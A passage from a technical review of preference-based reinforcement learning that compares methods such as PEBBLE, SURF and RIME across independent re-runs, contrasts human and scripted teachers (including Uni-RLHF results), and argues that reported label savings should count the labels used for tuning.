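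Bai and colleagues also point to overconfidence. Their method smooths the labels to limit the gap between two segments. With 1% smoothing, the target gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, the same gap at which SURF starts to accept pseudo-labels. On Cheetah-run with 100 correct comparisons, removing the smoothing lowered the average return from 714 to 609. So label smoothing seems to help when correct labels are scarce, even though it did little against wrong ones. They also found that the critic overestimated future reward by 32% under SURF and by 7% under their method, which also restrains the policy.

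Together with the re-runs by Metcalf and colleagues and by Muslimani and Taylor, the record against PEBBLE is mixed.

| Re-run | Teacher | SURF ahead | PEBBLE ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues, 50 comparisons | Perfect | 3 locomotion tasks | None |
| Metcalf and colleagues, 500 comparisons | Perfect | 2 locomotion tasks | Cheetah-run |
| Muslimani and Taylor | Perfect | 5 tasks | 4 tasks |
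| Bai and colleagues | Perfect | Neither group average | Both group averages |
| Cheng and colleagues | Up to 30% wrong | None | 6 tasks |

SURF's best independent result came with 50 comparisons, so it may be most useful when labels are very scarce and all correct. But PEBBLE clearly beat it on Muslimani and Taylor's cart-and-pole task, which allowed only 48 comparisons. The researchers who ran these independent tests were all presenting rival methods, so they had less reason to tune SURF than their own. Park and colleagues, who developed SURF, likewise had less reason to tune PEBBLE.

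### People and scripts on the same tasks

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected human labels on a much larger scale. They paid about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare clips from standard offline datasets, with 2,000 comparisons of four-second clips for each locomotion dataset. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from a script, and used each to train a policy on the recorded data. The table shows normalised scores averaged over three runs. TD3+BC, like IQL, is an offline learning algorithm. The simple reward network scores each step separately, while the transformer also considers the preceding steps.

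| Datasets | Algorithm and reward network | Scripted labels | Human labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 locomotion | IQL, simple | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| 9 locomotion | IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| 9 locomotion | TD3+BC, simple | 74.8 | 51.9 | 76.5 |
| 9 locomotion | TD3+BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| 6 maze navigation | IQL, simple | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| 9 robot hand | IQL, simple | 53.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

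With IQL, human labels were almost as good as scripted ones. With TD3+BC, they were 23 points worse using the simple network and 8 points better using the transformer. It's hard to say how useful a human label is when the result depends this much on the rest of the system. IQL may also hide differences in label quality. It scored about 109 on the walker's medium-expert dataset with either kind of label, but Luu and colleagues had reached 100.7 there with no reward.

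In some tasks, people were better teachers than scripts. A simulated car completed a left turn at a junction in 70% of attempts with human labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors. In the game Breakout, the score was 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people did better because they can see when a move will help later, whereas a script counts only the reward earned within the clip. Results with a perfect script are therefore not always an upper limit on results with human teachers.

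However, these human labels were unusually good. The workers received written criteria and five examples explained by experts. Yuan and colleagues mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded the labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on the left-turn task, five workers who went through the whole procedure agreed with the experts 98% of the time. The discarded answers and the experts' answers also took time, so the total human effort was greater than 2,000 comparisons.

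Cheng and colleagues asked five students from unrelated subjects to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. With 100 comparisons, their method, RIME, still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

The students probably did not get 40% of the answers wrong. Random errors at that rate would limit each answer to 0.03 bits by the formula above, or about 3 bits for all 100 comparisons, far too little to describe a backflip. The disagreements probably fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, or the students judged backflips by a different and equally sensible standard. Either way, reversing 40% of a script's answers at random would imitate these students poorly.

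Other trials with people are smaller or have no baseline. Lee, Smith and Abbeel taught PEBBLE new behaviours with at most 200 human comparisons each, and Bai and colleagues taught four behaviours, including a crouching march and a high jump, with 50 each. These trials show that a person can teach such behaviours with few comparisons, but not that a particular technique reduced the number needed. Muslimani and Taylor's study with sixteen people and Luu and colleagues' robot trials included baselines with the same number of labels. In these studies, SURF was tested with human labels only in the ten-comparison hopper trial, where its score collapsed.

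### Counting every label

A label saving compares the labels that two methods need for the same performance, so researchers need a curve for each method, drawn from several budgets such as 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 comparisons. Each point on a curve needs several runs. *B-Pref* averages the middle half of ten runs and gives a 95% confidence interval, which is a sensible standard. Both methods also need the same amount of tuning, and the labels used for tuning belong in the count:

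$$\text{saving factor} = \frac{n_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}} + v_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training labels a method needs to reach the target and $v$ the number used to choose its settings.

Suppose an old method with well-known settings needs 1,000 comparisons and a new one needs 100, plus 500 more to choose its confidence threshold, pseudo-label weight and crop length. The new method then needs 600 comparisons in total, which reduces the saving from a factor of 10 to 1.7. With more than 900 tuning comparisons, the saving would disappear. If the same settings worked on ten tasks, tuning would add only 50 comparisons per task and the factor would be 6.7. Reusing settings across tasks can therefore preserve much of the saving, but SURF, STRAPPER and VOTP all used different settings for different tasks.

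The figure of 500 is realistic. Suppose one setting gives a reward model that is right on 80% of new comparisons, another gives one that is right on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. The expected difference in accuracy reaches twice its standard error at about 460 held-out comparisons. If the person who labels them errs 10% of the time, the expected measured difference shrinks to 4 points, and the same test needs about 910 comparisons. Even then, the more accurate reward model may not produce the better agent, since the agent will visit situations that the held-out comparisons don't cover.

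The alternative is to train a whole agent with each setting, which can take more labels. Cheng and colleagues tried three values of one setting for RUNE, another baseline, on each task and reported the best. Their teacher was scripted, so this took only computing time. On a task with a budget of 500 comparisons per agent, a human teacher would have had to provide 1,500 labels, and the researchers would also have needed some way to tell which agent was best.

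Researchers in image classification had the same argument earlier. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues pointed out that many researchers trained models on 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers but used about 7,000 more to choose settings. When they tuned the purely supervised baseline as carefully as the semi-supervised methods, the gap between them shrank. They also found that adding unlabelled images from classes not in the labelled data could make a classifier worse than using no unlabelled data.

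Measuring a saving properly with people would take many hours of labeling, but it is feasible. Testing two methods at five budgets from 50 to 800, with ten runs at each, would require 31,000 comparisons, because every agent produces its own clips for the teacher to judge. At three to five seconds each, that is 26 to 43 hours of work. A smaller study could first map the curves using scripted teachers that make mistakes, then use people only near the point where the two methods seem to match. Five runs of the new method with 100 comparisons, and five each of the old one with 200 and 400, would need 3,500 comparisons, or about three to five hours.
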